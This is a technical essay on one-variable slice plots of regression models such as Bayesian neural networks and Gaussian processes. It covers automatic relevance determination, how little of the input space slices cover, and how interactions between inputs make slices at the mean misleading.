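# One-variable slice plots of learned regression models: what they show, where they mislead, and what can replace them

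## The fitted function and MacKay's one-variable plots

Regression estimates one numerical quantity from others. A metallurgist may want to predict the strength of an aluminium plate from its composition and heat treatment, or the manager of a large building may want to predict its hot water use from the weather and the time of year. In either case, someone collects past examples, each with its input values and the corresponding output, and a computer searches for a rule that predicts the output from the inputs. A rule with two inputs can be drawn as a surface, but one with ten or thirty cannot, and people end up using its predictions without knowing how any particular input affects them.

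A common way to inspect a learned regression model is to draw a one-variable slice plot, which shows how the predictions change as one input moves through its range and all the others stay at their average values. Scientists were drawing slice plots of flexible regression models by the 1990s. The practice is associated with David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist whose Bayesian methods materials scientists adopted in that decade.

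### What a trained model consists of

In regression, we assume that an output $y$ equals an unknown function of the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ plus noise. Training produces an estimate of that function, called the fitted function $f$, which the model uses to predict $y$ from the inputs.

Kandola (2001) points out in *Interpretable Modelling with Sparse Kernels* that infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples. Every method therefore has to add an assumption to choose $f$, most often smoothness, which means that similar inputs should give similar outputs. A plot of $f$ therefore shows the model's behaviour, which matches that of the metal or the building only to the extent that the model is right.

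For a linear model nobody needs a plot. Its fitted function is

$$f(x) = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n,$$

and each weight has a plain meaning: raise $x_k$ by one unit and the prediction changes by $w_k$, whatever the other inputs are. Kandola, Gunn and colleagues, in *Data Driven Knowledge Extraction of Materials Properties*, fitted such a model to 290 records of aluminium alloy plate. They had ten inputs, among them the plate's final thickness, its silicon content and the percentage by which the factory stretched it. The output was proof stress, the stress that leaves the metal permanently stretched by 0.2%. They first put all the inputs on a common scale, and on that scale stretching got a weight of 21.5 and thickness a weight of −18.1. So the model has stretched plates stronger and thick plates weaker, which is what the physics leads one to expect.

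However, the linear model was the least accurate of those tested. Its mean squared error on new data was 145.0, compared with 84.2 for a neural network. These correspond to typical errors of about 12 and about 9 megapascals.

A neural network of the kind that MacKay used in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* has the form

$$f(x) = b + \sum_j v_j h_j, \qquad h_j = \tanh\Big(c_j + \sum_k w_{jk}x_k\Big).$$

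Each $h_j$ is a "hidden unit", which computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and applies the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve. The network then takes a weighted sum of the hidden units. Kandola and colleagues got their best results with seven hidden units. With ten inputs, that network has 85 adjustable numbers (70 weights into the hidden units, 7 out of them, and 8 constants).

None of the 85 does the job that a weight does in the linear model. The effect of a small change in input $k$ is

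$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k} = \sum_j v_j\, w_{jk}\,(1 - h_j^2),$$

and since every $h_j$ depends on every input, the effect of stretching the plate can differ from one alloy composition to the next. The numbers are not even unique. Renumbering the hidden units leaves $f$ as it was, and so does reversing the sign of everything that goes into and out of one unit. With seven units that gives 7! × 2⁷, or 645,120, different settings of the weights for exactly the same fitted function.

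Bhadeshia (1999) points out in *Neural Networks in Materials Science* that the interactions a network has learned between inputs are implicit in its weights and hard to find there. He recommends making predictions with the network and seeing how they vary with the inputs. He also objects to the term "black box", because the equation and its coefficients are open to anyone. Kandola and colleagues hold that the network lacks transparency. I think both are right about different things, since anyone with a computer can evaluate the equation, but it can't be understood just by reading it.

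### Two model families with error bars

Slice plots of this kind grew up around two families of models, and both supply an error bar with every prediction.

The first is the Bayesian neural network. Ordinary training looks for the single set of weights that minimises the squared error on the examples, usually with a penalty on large weights to keep $f$ from fitting noise. The Bayesian version treats the penalty as a prior probability distribution, under which small weights, and hence smooth functions, are more likely before any data are seen. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the data to give a probability to every possible set of weights. Each set defines a function. The average of these functions, weighted by probability, serves as the prediction, and their spread serves as the error bar. Bhadeshia explains that this is useful because many functions fit the data about equally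 well but differ where examples are sparse or noisy, so the error bars widen there. MacKay imitated the averaging with a committee. He trained about twenty networks for each problem and averaged the predictions of the better ones, nine in one case.

A Gaussian process, the second family, has no weights. *Prediction of Deformed and Annealed Microstructures Using Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bailer-Jones, Sabin and colleagues, 1997) describes it as a neural network already summed over all possible weights. The model assumes that the outputs at any collection of input points follow a joint Gaussian distribution, with a covariance function that makes outputs more strongly correlated the closer their inputs are. This assumption and the training examples give a Gaussian distribution for the output at any new point. Its mean is the fitted function, and its standard deviation is the error bar. Each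 input has its own length scale, roughly the distance one has to move along that input before the output can change much.

### Which inputs matter: automatic relevance determination

MacKay could use automatic relevance determination (ARD) to get information about single inputs from a network. ARD gives each input its own regularisation constant, which sets how heavily the model penalises large weights on that input, and infers these constants from the data.

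MacKay described it in his account of a contest that the American Society of Heating, Refrigeration and Air Conditioning Engineers ran from December 1992 to April 1993. Part A supplied 2,926 hourly records from a building, which the contestants later learned was a university engineering centre in Texas. They had to predict its use of electricity, cooling water and heating water over the following 54 days from temperature, humidity, sunshine and wind. Nobody knew how much of the past weather mattered, so MacKay included moving averages over 2.5, 24 and 72 hours, and a 144-hour average for temperature. He also included several encodings of the hour, the week, the year and the holidays.

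That many inputs would normally do harm. In a finite data set even a useless input correlates a little with the output by chance, and an ordinary network gives it some weight. ARD deals with this by sorting the weights into classes, one class $c$ for all the weights that lead from a given input to the hidden units, plus a few classes for the rest. The prior probability of a set of weights is then proportional to

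$$\exp\Big(-\sum_c \alpha_c \sum_{i \in c} \tfrac{1}{2}w_i^2\Big).$$

A large $\alpha_c$ holds the weights of input $c$ close to zero. To choose the constants, MacKay maximised the "evidence", the probability that the model gives to the observed data after averaging over all weights. In practice this comes down to training the network, updating each constant by

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_c} = \frac{\sum_{i \in c} w_i^2}{\gamma_c},$$

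and training again. Here $\gamma_c$ is the number of weights in the class that the data actually pin down. Suppose an input has little to do with the output. Its weights come out small, so its constant goes up, so the next round of training makes the weights smaller still. An input that the model needs keeps its large weights and its small constant. MacKay optimised 28 such constants at once in each model for part A, which took about a day per model on a workstation of the time.

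MacKay's entry won by a clear margin, but it is less certain how much ARD contributed. When he trained his final networks further without ARD, using only three constants, their error on held-back data rose by 5 to 30%. On the contest's test data the difference was smaller, and for heating water the version without ARD did slightly better. MacKay suspected that ARD helped mainly by guiding his choice of inputs.

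The constants can also indicate how relevant each input is, though only qualitatively, according to MacKay. By this measure, the time of year and the current temperature were the most relevant inputs for heating water. Average humidity over 72 hours also mattered, but current humidity did not.

Gunn and Kandola (2001), in *Structural Modelling with Sparse Kernels*, found that the ranking was not always stable. They tested ARD on an artificial problem with ten inputs, only five of which affect the output. With MacKay's way of setting the constants, ARD dropped one of those five from the ranking in five of ten data sets. A slower method, which draws random samples of the weights and constants from their probability distribution, kept it in all ten. They also note that ARD selects inputs but cannot detect interactions between them.

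Even a perfect ranking would leave out the direction and shape of each input's effect. When Gunn and Kandola ran ARD on ten random splits of what appear to be the same aluminium plate data, silicon ranked first in seven splits and second in the other three. These rankings don't show whether more silicon makes the plate stronger or weaker. The linear model of Kandola and colleagues has a negative weight for silicon (−8.0, with an uncertainty of 3.6), but the silicon term rises in their most accurate model, which is built from separate terms for single inputs and small groups of inputs. The ARD constants are compatible with either direction because they depend on the size of the weights, not their sign. To find out what the network does with silicon, one has to evaluate $f$ at different silicon contents.

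### The slice plot

Let $m_1, \dots, m_n$ be the means of the inputs over the training data. The slice plot for input $j$ is the graph of

$$s_j(x_j) = f(m_1, \dots, m_{j-1},\, x_j,\, m_{j+1}, \dots, m_n).$$

The fixed values of the other inputs make up the anchor point. The mean is the usual choice, but any set of values gives a slice.

The procedure is short:

1. Train the model, and leave it alone from then on.
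2. Compute the mean of every input, and the minimum and maximum of input $j$.
3. Build an artificial table of, say, 100 rows. Column $j$ climbs in even steps from the minimum to the maximum, and every other column repeats its mean.
4. Run each row through $f$, and record the prediction and its error bar.
5. Plot the predictions against $x_j$, then do the same for the next input.

Plotting the slices for ten inputs requires a thousand evaluations of $f$, which take very little time. The method needs no access to the weights, so it works equally well for a network, a committee of networks or a Gaussian process. All the slices share one value, $f(m_1, \dots, m_n)$, the prediction when every input is at its average.

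There is a class of functions for which these curves give the complete truth about $f$. A function is additive if it is a sum of one-variable functions,

$$f(x) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n),$$

so that no input changes the effect of another. In that case fixing the other inputs turns their terms into constants, and $s_j$ is simply $f_j$ moved up or down. Take

$$f(x) = 2 + 3x_1 + x_2^2 - 4x_3$$

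with means of 1, 2 and 0.5. The slice for the second input is $2 + 3 + x_2^2 - 2$, or $3 + x_2^2$. Had the anchor point been $x_1 = 3$ and $x_3 = 0$, the slice would have been $11 + x_2^2$, the same parabola eight units higher.

Now add a term $x_1x_2$ to the function. The slice at the means becomes $3 + x_2 + x_2^2$, and the slice at the other anchor point $11 + 3x_2 + x_2^2$. These are different curves:

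| Value of $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive function, anchor at the means | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Additive function, other anchor | 11 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 27 |
| With $x_1x_2$ added, anchor at the means | 3 | 5 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| With $x_1x_2$ added, other anchor | 11 | 15 | 21 | 29 | 39 |

In the first pair of rows the gap is always 8. In the second it grows from 8 to 16.

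If $f$ is additive, the slices determine it everywhere, because $f$ equals the sum of the $n$ slices minus $n-1$ times the prediction at the means. In the example, the slices are $4 + 3x_1$, $3 + x_2^2$ and $9 - 4x_3$, and the prediction at the means is 7. Subtracting 14 from the sum of the slices gives the original formula.

The term $x_1x_2$ is an interaction, a part of $f$ that no sum of one-variable functions can reproduce. Gunn and Kandola expand a general function into a constant, terms in one variable, terms in two, and so on up to a single term in all the variables. With ten inputs, the expansion has up to 1,024 terms, of which an additive function uses at most eleven. Whether a fitted function is additive depends on the data and the model, and there is no reason to expect it in general. When Kandola and colleagues fitted the plate data with a method that drops unnecessary terms,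 20 remained, including terms in two and three variables.

### Where the plots come from

The closest MacKay came to proposing one-variable plots was a 1997 study by Bailer-Jones and colleagues, which he co-authored. They wanted to predict the size of the grains that form in an aluminium–magnesium alloy when it is compressed and then heated. They fitted a Gaussian process to 57 measurements, with local strain, heating temperature and heating time as inputs. The length scales indicated that the three inputs were about equally relevant, but not how each one affected grain size. So they plotted the predicted grain area against each input in turn, with the other two held constant, and put error bars on the curves.

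They learned much more from the plots than from the length scales. The trends broadly agreed with what metallurgists already knew, except that the curve for heating time dipped slightly at the long end. The error bars were wide there because few samples had been heated that long, so they concluded that the true curve could just as well level off. They also marked some measurements on one of the plots, and warned that they had fitted the model to the entire training set, not only to the points shown. The warning applies to slice plots generally, since most of the evidence behind the curve comes from examples that are not on the slice.

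They do not describe the constants as means or present the plots as a new method. MacKay's account of the energy contest contains no slice plots. It does include scatter plots of predicted heating water against temperature, in which the other inputs change from hour to hour along with the temperature. He drew them because the contest rules suggested it, and they showed that his model predicted a shift in this relation in the test period.

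Kandola and colleagues describe the version with means, in which they vary one input between its minimum and maximum "whilst setting the other variables to be at their means". They cite MacKay for Bayesian learning and for ARD, but give no source for the plots. Bhadeshia, whose review plots weld toughness against oxygen content with all other inputs unchanged, credits MacKay with the treatment of error bars. This evidence indicates that MacKay used slice plots and developed many of the methods used with them, but not that he invented or formally proposed them. The idea is simple enough that several people probably had it independently.

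### The same plot in other fields

Ecologists use a similar method, the profile method of Lek and colleagues, which has several anchor points instead of one. *Sensitivity analysis for a neural network*, a tutorial for the programming language R, describes the procedure. The analyst holds all the other inputs at their minimum and sweeps the input of interest, then repeats the sweep with the others at, for example, their 20th percentile and their maximum. This produces a few curves for each input.

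This adds a rough check for interactions. If $f$ is additive, the curves in a family are parallel, as in the first two rows of the table above, so curves that fan out or cross mean that $f$ is not additive. Parallel curves are much weaker evidence that $f$ is additive, because the method moves all the other inputs up and down together. Suppose $f(x) = x_1(x_2 - x_3)$, with each input spread evenly between 0 and 1. At every anchor point in the family, $x_2$ equals $x_3$, so the profile for $x_1$ consists of flat lines at zero, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that $x_1$ has no effect.

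Commercial software can now draw a single slice with one click. The default graph in Ansys' machine-learning tool, documented in *Visualize*, shows the prediction as a line and its uncertainty as a shaded band. The other inputs are held at fixed values, which the user can change. In *Plot response 1D*, Broløs and Cave offer a similar function for the modelling library Feyn because, they say, a model with more than two inputs is difficult to visualise. The textbook chapter *Ceteris Paribus Plots* teaches the same method, but fixes the other inputs at their values in a single real case from the data. It treats these plots as the natural place to start learning about model interpretation.

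Visualisation researchers call the choice of anchor the "focus point selection problem". *Sliceplorer* (Torsney-Weir, Sedlmair and Möller, 2017) addresses it by drawing slices through many sampled points. Others doubt that a few slices are enough. In *Interpretable Architecture Neural Networks for Function Visualization*, Zhang and Apley (2023) call plots of one or two inputs with the rest held fixed an "oversimplified and incomplete picture of the model". Kandola and colleagues said much the same in 1999, in the passage that describes the method, where they call the information "very local" and the process "very limited in high dimensional problems".

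## How little of the input space the slices cover

Slice plots give only local information about a model with many inputs, because they cover very little of its input space. *The Impact Toughness of C–Mn Steel Arc–Welds* (Bhadeshia, MacKay and Svensson, 1995) describes a Bayesian neural network that predicts how much energy a steel weld absorbs before it breaks, using 14 inputs that include carbon content, yield strength and test temperature. At 10 values per input, the slices of a 14-input model take 140 evaluations of $f$, while a grid with every combination of those values has $10^{14}$ points. At a million evaluations per second, the slices would take less than a millisecond and the grid about three years.

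The data also cover little of the input space. Bhadeshia and colleagues had 181 welds and trained on 100 of them, while a grid with only a high and a low value for each input has 16,384 points. So most combinations of inputs have no similar weld to check a prediction against. The model still makes a prediction for every combination, and a user may ask for any of them.

### The ball inside the cube

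Sensitivity analysis studies how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty of a model's output. Researchers in that field call the same practice "one-at-a-time" analysis. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against it, which it calls "possibly definitive". *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) restates the argument as follows.

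Rescale each input so that its range has length 1. The possible inputs then fill a cube with sides of length 1. Put the anchor point at the centre. Each slice runs in a straight line from the middle of one face to the middle of the opposite face, so it never gets further than ½ from the centre. All the slices therefore lie inside the ball that just touches the faces. With $n$ inputs, the ball's share of the cube is

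$$\frac{\pi^{n/2}}{2^n\,\Gamma(n/2+1)},$$

where $\Gamma(n/2+1)$ is the factorial of $n/2$ when $n$ is even, and extends the factorial to the values in between when $n$ is odd.

| Number of inputs | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's share of the cube | 0.785 | 0.524 | 0.164 | 0.0025 | 0.00004 |
| Number of corners | 4 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
| Distance to a corner, in ball radii | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

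For ten inputs, Saltelli and colleagues conclude that one-at-a-time analysis leaves over 99.75% of the space unexplored. The ball's share of the cube falls so fast because each added input gives the cube more corners and moves them further from the centre. With 14 inputs, a random point in the cube is typically about 1.1 from the centre, more than twice the ball's radius.

The argument assumes that the mean is in the middle of each range, which is seldom true of real data. In the weld data, for example, silicon ranges from 0.28 to 1.14%, with a mean of 0.49%. Slices through an off-centre mean can extend outside the ball, but they still miss nearly all the corners.

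Real data rarely fill a cube evenly. Suppose instead that the 14 inputs are independent and each has a standard normal distribution. The squared distance of a data point from the mean point then averages 14, so a typical point lies about 3.7 standard deviations away. Only about one point in a million lies within one standard deviation of the mean point. Many welds have an average carbon content or an average yield strength, but hardly any are average in all 14 inputs. The slices therefore all pass through a very unusual case.

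### Why coverage alone does not prove a slice wrong

The volume that slices cover doesn't measure how much an analysis reveals about $f$. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls the figure for ten inputs "a very generous upper bound", since the slices form a thin cross inside the ball. A set of lines has no volume, but neither does any finite set of points, including the random samples that Saltelli and colleagues recommend instead. The 99.75% shows only that one-at-a-time analysis evaluates no points near the corners.

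This low coverage doesn't matter if $f$ is additive, because the slices then determine $f$ everywhere, including at the corners. Saltelli and colleagues make an exception only for linear models because they have two cruder measures in mind, the derivative at one point and the difference between the predictions at an input's two extremes. Both fail when an input has a curved effect. A slice plot shows the whole curve, so it needs only additivity.

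Smoothness helps too, since a few evaluations can fully determine a simple function. Suppose $f$ is a quadratic polynomial in 14 inputs. It has 1 constant, 14 linear terms, 14 squares and 91 products of two different inputs. That makes 120 coefficients, so 120 well-placed evaluations would determine $f$ over the whole cube. The slices use 140 evaluations, but if every input has a mean of zero, all 91 products vanish on every slice, and the slices recover only the other 29 coefficients.

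For a less tidy function, the question is how far smoothness reaches. The usual covariance function for Gaussian processes gives the outputs at two points a distance $d$ apart a correlation of

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

if all inputs share the length scale $\ell$. This is the correlation before the model has seen any data. Between the mean point and a typical data point in the bell-shaped cloud, $d^2$ is 14. With a length scale of five standard deviations, the correlation is 0.76, so the value at the mean says a good deal about the value at the data point. With a length scale of one standard deviation it is 0.0009, and the two values have practically nothing to do with each other.

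So the geometry is a reason to distrust slices of a model with many inputs, but it doesn't show that any particular slice is misleading. Judging one requires knowing whether the inputs interact.

### How common the practice is

Saltelli and colleagues also checked how often researchers vary one input at a time. They found around 6,000 journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that dealt with sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty. They took the twenty most cited from each of 19 subject areas, which came to 324 papers because some belonged to several areas, and kept 280 after discarding those without a relevant analysis. Of these, 34% varied one input at a time and 41% used a global method, which moves several inputs together or repeats the one-at-a-time procedure from many starting points. The other 25% had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. Only 7% of the models were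 demonstrably linear.

The same paper gives several other figures for the share of deficient papers. The abstract gives 42%, which matches the annex's counts of 215 one-at-a-time entries and 297 global ones, leaving out the unclear cases. Some papers are counted under more than one subject. The conclusion gives "up to 65%", but also just over 20% if every model of unclear linearity is counted as linear. A fair estimate seems to be between a third and two-fifths.

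An earlier survey found this flaw much more often. In *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), an article on the university research news site UABDivulga, Saltelli reports that 96 in 100 analyses published in 2014 had it. The survey used text mining and recognised a global analysis only if the paper named one of the known techniques. Saltelli and colleagues later said that this probably undercounts global analyses.

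*Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) cites both surveys for the claim that most applications still favour the one-at-a-time method. The hand count doesn't show a majority, but it covers only highly cited papers, and the method may well be more common in ordinary ones. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of work on valuing investments that can be postponed or abandoned, still called it the most common way to do a sensitivity analysis. None of these surveys specifically counts slice plots of learned regression models.

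Saltelli and colleagues suggest reasons why people still vary one input at a time. The results are easy to interpret, because any change in the output must come from the input that moved. Moving many inputs at once also makes a simulation more likely to crash, and it may reveal an inconveniently wide range of outcomes. The worry about crashes doesn't apply to a trained network, which returns a number for any combination of inputs, sensible or not.

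### Ranking inputs by the height of their slices

Someone with 14 slice plots will want to know which inputs matter most, and the obvious answer is those with the tallest curves. The height of a slice is

$$H_j = \max s_j - \min s_j.$$

Sensitivity analysts draw a similar comparison as a "tornado plot", a bar chart with one bar per input. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) considers the one-way method behind these plots most suitable for linear models. For learned models, Cortez and Embrechts apply sensitivity analysis to neural networks and support vector machines in *Opening Black Box Data Mining Models Using Sensitivity Analysis*. The software that Cortez documents in *Importance* measures how important inputs are by moving them through their ranges.

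In a linear model, $H_j$ is the size of the input's weight times the length of its range, so the ranking of inputs depends on their ranges. For example, temperature had a fairly small role in Bhadeshia and colleagues' relevance chart for the welds, and they pointed out that the tests covered only 80 degrees. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) compared several more elaborate, global methods in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*. The methods mostly ranked the inputs similarly, but the choice of ranges was critical for all of them.

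Ranking inputs by the height of their slices also gives too much weight to extreme values. Suppose two inputs are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first slice is a straight line that rises by 10. The second is flat up to 0.98 and then climbs steadily by 12. The second input ranks higher by height, although its slice is flat for 98% of cases. Ranking by the standard deviation of the slice over the data gives a more sensible order, with about 2.9 for the first input and 1.0 for the second.

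Interactions do more damage, and no better summary of the slices can repair it. Take

$$f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2x_3,$$

with independent standard normal inputs. At the means, the slices for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are flat lines of height zero, so both inputs come last. Yet their product accounts for 90% of the variance of $f$. Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs. A ranking by slice height would never pick up those inputs if each is harmless when the others are average.

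### ARD relevance as a ranking

The constants from automatic relevance determination rank the inputs without depending on an anchor point. Bhadeshia and colleagues ranked the weld network's inputs this way in a bar chart, where a taller bar means larger weights. The welding process, yield strength, nitrogen and acicular ferrite (a fine-grained form of iron) had large effects. Carbon had a small effect, which surprised them at first.

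They explained that carbon affects toughness through strength and microstructure, which the network received as separate inputs. A slice for carbon holds those inputs constant, so it would hide carbon's influence through them. They therefore used a physical model of welding to recalculate the other inputs for each new composition. When they raised manganese from 0.5 to 2.0% in this way, the calculated yield strength rose from 403 to 539 megapascals. The predicted toughness at low temperatures improved up to 1.5% manganese and then fell. They explained the curves for carbon in the same way.

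There is another possible reason for carbon's short bar, which came to light later. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes*, built an artificial problem in which eight inputs matter equally:

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{8} A_j \sin(\phi_j x_j) + \text{noise}.$$

Each input is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The frequencies $\phi_j$ rise in equal steps from $\pi/10$, where the sine is almost a straight line over that range, to $\pi$, where it completes a full wave. The amplitudes $A_j$ give every term a variance of one. In the original test, a Gaussian process was fitted to 300 points, and the inverse of each length scale was taken as the input's relevance and averaged over 200 data sets. Inputs with nearly linear effects scored far lower than those with wavy effects. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues repeated the test in *Variable selection for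 Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (2017) and found that ARD gave half of the inputs a relevance close to zero.

A length scale measures how far an input can move before the function bends. Even a steep straight line never bends, so an input with a strong linear effect gets a long length scale and looks irrelevant. Slice height is a much better measure of relevance here. The function is additive, and the slices of the true function have heights between 2.6 and 3.4, with the nearly linear inputs having the tallest slices.

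These experiments used Gaussian processes, but something similar could happen in MacKay's networks. A hidden unit that contributes $v\tanh(wx)$ is almost a straight line of slope $vw$ when $w$ is small, so if $v$ is large, the effect can be steep even though the input weight is small. The prior also penalises large $v$, and the experiments don't show how strong the bias would be in these networks. But a short bar for carbon could still be consistent with a strong, nearly linear effect.

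Paananen and colleagues propose two replacements that start from the training points instead of the mean. The first changes one input slightly at each training point and measures how much the predictive distribution changes. If the error bar is constant, this reduces to the local slope divided by the error bar. The second varies the input over the values that are plausible given the other inputs at that point, and computes the variance of the prediction. Both methods average their results over the training points. With normally distributed inputs, they gave the eight inputs almost equal scores. With evenly spread inputs, they still scored the inputs with wavy effects higher, though by less than ARD did.

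*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance* (Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for Bayesian neural networks based on the covariance between each input and the network's predictions. It scores an input by how much the distribution of the other covariances shifts when that input's covariance is set to zero. This accounts for inputs that vary together, but it may err in the opposite direction from ARD. If an input has a U-shaped effect centred on its mean, and its values are spread symmetrically, its covariance with the prediction is zero, and the method can miss an effect that would be obvious in a slice plot.

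## What a slice at the mean misses when variables act jointly

A single slice can be right even if the fitted function is not additive. In $x_1 + x_2x_3$, for example, $x_2$ and $x_3$ interact, but the slice for $x_1$ is a straight line with slope 1 at every anchor point, and only its height changes. The slice for input $j$ is wrong only when input $j$ interacts with another input.

### When the anchor point makes no difference

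Write $c$ for the values of all the inputs except $j$, so that the fitted function is $f(x_j, c)$. Two slices have the same shape if one is the other moved up or down, which means that the gap between them is the same at every $x_j$. The slices for $x_j$ have the same shape at all anchor points exactly when

$$f(x_j, c) = g(x_j) + h(c)$$

for some functions $g$ and $h$.

Subtracting one slice from another gives half of the proof. If $f$ has this form, the slices at $c$ and $c'$ differ by $h(c) - h(c')$, which doesn't contain $x_j$, as Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) point out in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*.

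For the other half, suppose that all the slices do have the same shape. Choose any fixed value $a$ of input $j$, and compare the slice at $c$ with the slice at the means $m$. The gap between them at $x_j$ must equal the gap at $a$:

$$f(x_j, c) - f(x_j, m) = f(a, c) - f(a, m).$$

Moving one term to the other side gives

$$f(x_j, c) = f(x_j, m) + \big[f(a, c) - f(a, m)\big].$$

The first term on the right depends only on $x_j$, and the bracket depends only on $c$, so $f$ has the required form. The first term is also the slice at the mean, so when the condition holds, the slice plot is $g$ up to a constant.

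For a smooth function the condition means that the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_j \partial x_k$ is zero everywhere, for every other input $k$. In a network with one layer of tanh units this derivative is

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k} = -2\sum_i v_i\, w_{ij}\, w_{ik}\, h_i\,(1-h_i^2),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to hidden unit $i$. It vanishes everywhere only if each unit that contributes to the output ignores at least one of the two inputs, or if the units happen to cancel exactly. Training rarely produces either, so a network's slices will nearly always change shape a little from one anchor to the next. What matters in practice is how much.

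Sometimes the change is negligible. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 points from $y = x_1^2 + x_2$ plus noise, and fitted a model that could include an interaction between the two inputs. The slices for $x_1$ through the data points were nearly identical parabolas at different heights, because the model had correctly learned almost no interaction.

### Flat slices through a product

Suppose $f = x_1x_2$, where the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The two inputs fully determine the output, which ranges from −1 to 1. Both inputs have mean zero, so the slice for $x_1$ is $x_1 \cdot 0$, a flat line at zero, and so is the slice for $x_2$. Anyone who saw only these two plots would conclude that the output is always zero and that neither input has any effect.

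At the anchor $x_2 = a$, the slice for $x_1$ is a straight line with slope $a$. The slope ranges from −1 to 1 across anchors, and it is zero only at the mean.

Averaging the slices over the data doesn't help here, because the upward and downward slopes cancel. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026) makes the general point that the averaged curve, called partial dependence, contains only a constant and the input's separate effect, so it carries no information about the input's interactions. In this example there is no separate effect, so the averaged curve is flat too.

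The spread of the slices does reveal the interaction. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures this spread with an index. At each value of $x_j$, it takes the variance of the effect of $x_j$ over the data points, then averages these variances over $x_j$ and takes the square root. For $x_1x_2$, the variance at a given $x_1$ is $x_1^2/3$, which averages 1/9, so the index is 1/3. The standard deviation of $f$ is also 1/3, since all of its variation comes from the interaction.

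Other products cause less trouble. If $f$ is a product of one-variable functions, $f = h_1(x_1)\,h_2(x_2)\cdots h_n(x_n)$, then the slice for $x_j$ is $h_j$ multiplied by the values of all the other factors at the anchor. The slice therefore has the same shape as $h_j$ up to a scale factor, but it is flat if that scale factor is zero and upside down if it is negative. Liu and Hiabu build a regression model out of such products and require every $h_j$ to be positive, which prevents both problems within each product.

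The mean can also fall on a boundary between two opposite effects. Goldstein and colleagues use the example

$$y = 0.2x_1 - 5x_2 + 10x_2\,[x_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise},$$

where the bracket is 1 if $x_3$ is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. All three inputs are again spread evenly between −1 and 1. The output falls steeply with $x_2$ when $x_3$ is negative and rises just as steeply when it isn't. In a sample of 1,000 points, the mean of $x_3$ will typically be about 0.02 away from zero, on either side with equal probability. If a model learned this function perfectly, its slice for $x_2$ would be a line with slope 5 in about half of all samples and slope −5 in the rest. A real model would blur the jump, but its slice could still change direction because of a tiny difference in the data. Both lines are correct descriptions of half the cases.

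### The slice at the average is not the average slice

A slice at the means puts average values of the other inputs into $f$, which generally gives a different curve from averaging the outputs of $f$ over individual cases. The slice therefore does not necessarily show an input's typical effect.

For $f = x_1x_2^2$ on the same ranges, the slice for $x_1$ at $x_2 = 0$ is flat. The average of $x_2^2$ is 1/3, so the average slice is the line $x_1/3$. This time nothing cancels, because raising $x_1$ raises the output at every value of $x_2$ except zero, where the slice is taken.

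A Taylor expansion shows where the gap comes from. Let $\bar s_j$ be the average of $f(x_j, c)$ over the data, and expand $f$ around the means of the held inputs, keeping $x_j$ as it is. The first-order terms drop out, since deviations from a mean average to zero. What remains is

$$\bar s_j(x_j) - s_j(x_j) \approx \frac12 \sum_{k \ne j}\sum_{l \ne j} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_k\,\partial x_l}(x_j, m)\;\mathrm{Cov}(x_k, x_l).$$

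The gap depends on how strongly $f$ curves in the held inputs and on how much those inputs vary. For $x_1x_2^2$, the curvature in $x_2$ is $2x_1$ and the variance of $x_2$ is 1/3, so the gap is half their product, $x_1/3$. The formula is exact here because $f$ is quadratic in $x_2$.

The covariances between different inputs matter as well. For $f = x_1x_2x_3$, with all three means at zero, the slice for $x_1$ is flat, while the average slice is a line whose slope is the covariance of $x_2$ and $x_3$. (If $x_1$ is itself correlated with the other inputs, both curves run into a further problem, since they then use combinations of values that may never occur.)

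If input $j$ doesn't interact with the others, the curvature in the held inputs is the same at every $x_j$. The gap between the slice and the average slice is then constant, so the slice has the right shape at a slightly wrong height. But agreement between the two curves is no evidence that the inputs act separately. For $x_1x_2$, there is no curvature in $x_2$, so the curves agree exactly, and neither shows the interaction.

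### Effects at the mean and average effects

Many models predict a probability, and there the gap can be large even if the inputs enter in the simplest possible way. Suppose that the log-odds of some event are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = x + u,$$

where $u$ is 3 for half the population and −3 for the other half. The slope of $p$ with respect to $x$ is $p(1-p)$. At $x = 0$ and the mean of $u$, which is also zero, $p$ is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. But nobody has $u = 0$. At $x = 0$ the people in the two groups have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and in both groups the slope is 0.045. The slice at the mean thus overstates the effect by a factor of more than five.

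The slice as a whole is misleading too. Between $x = -3$ and $x = 3$ it climbs from 0.05 to 0.95, while the average probability rises only from 0.25 to 0.75. In this range the slice is steepest at $x = 0$, where the average curve is flattest.

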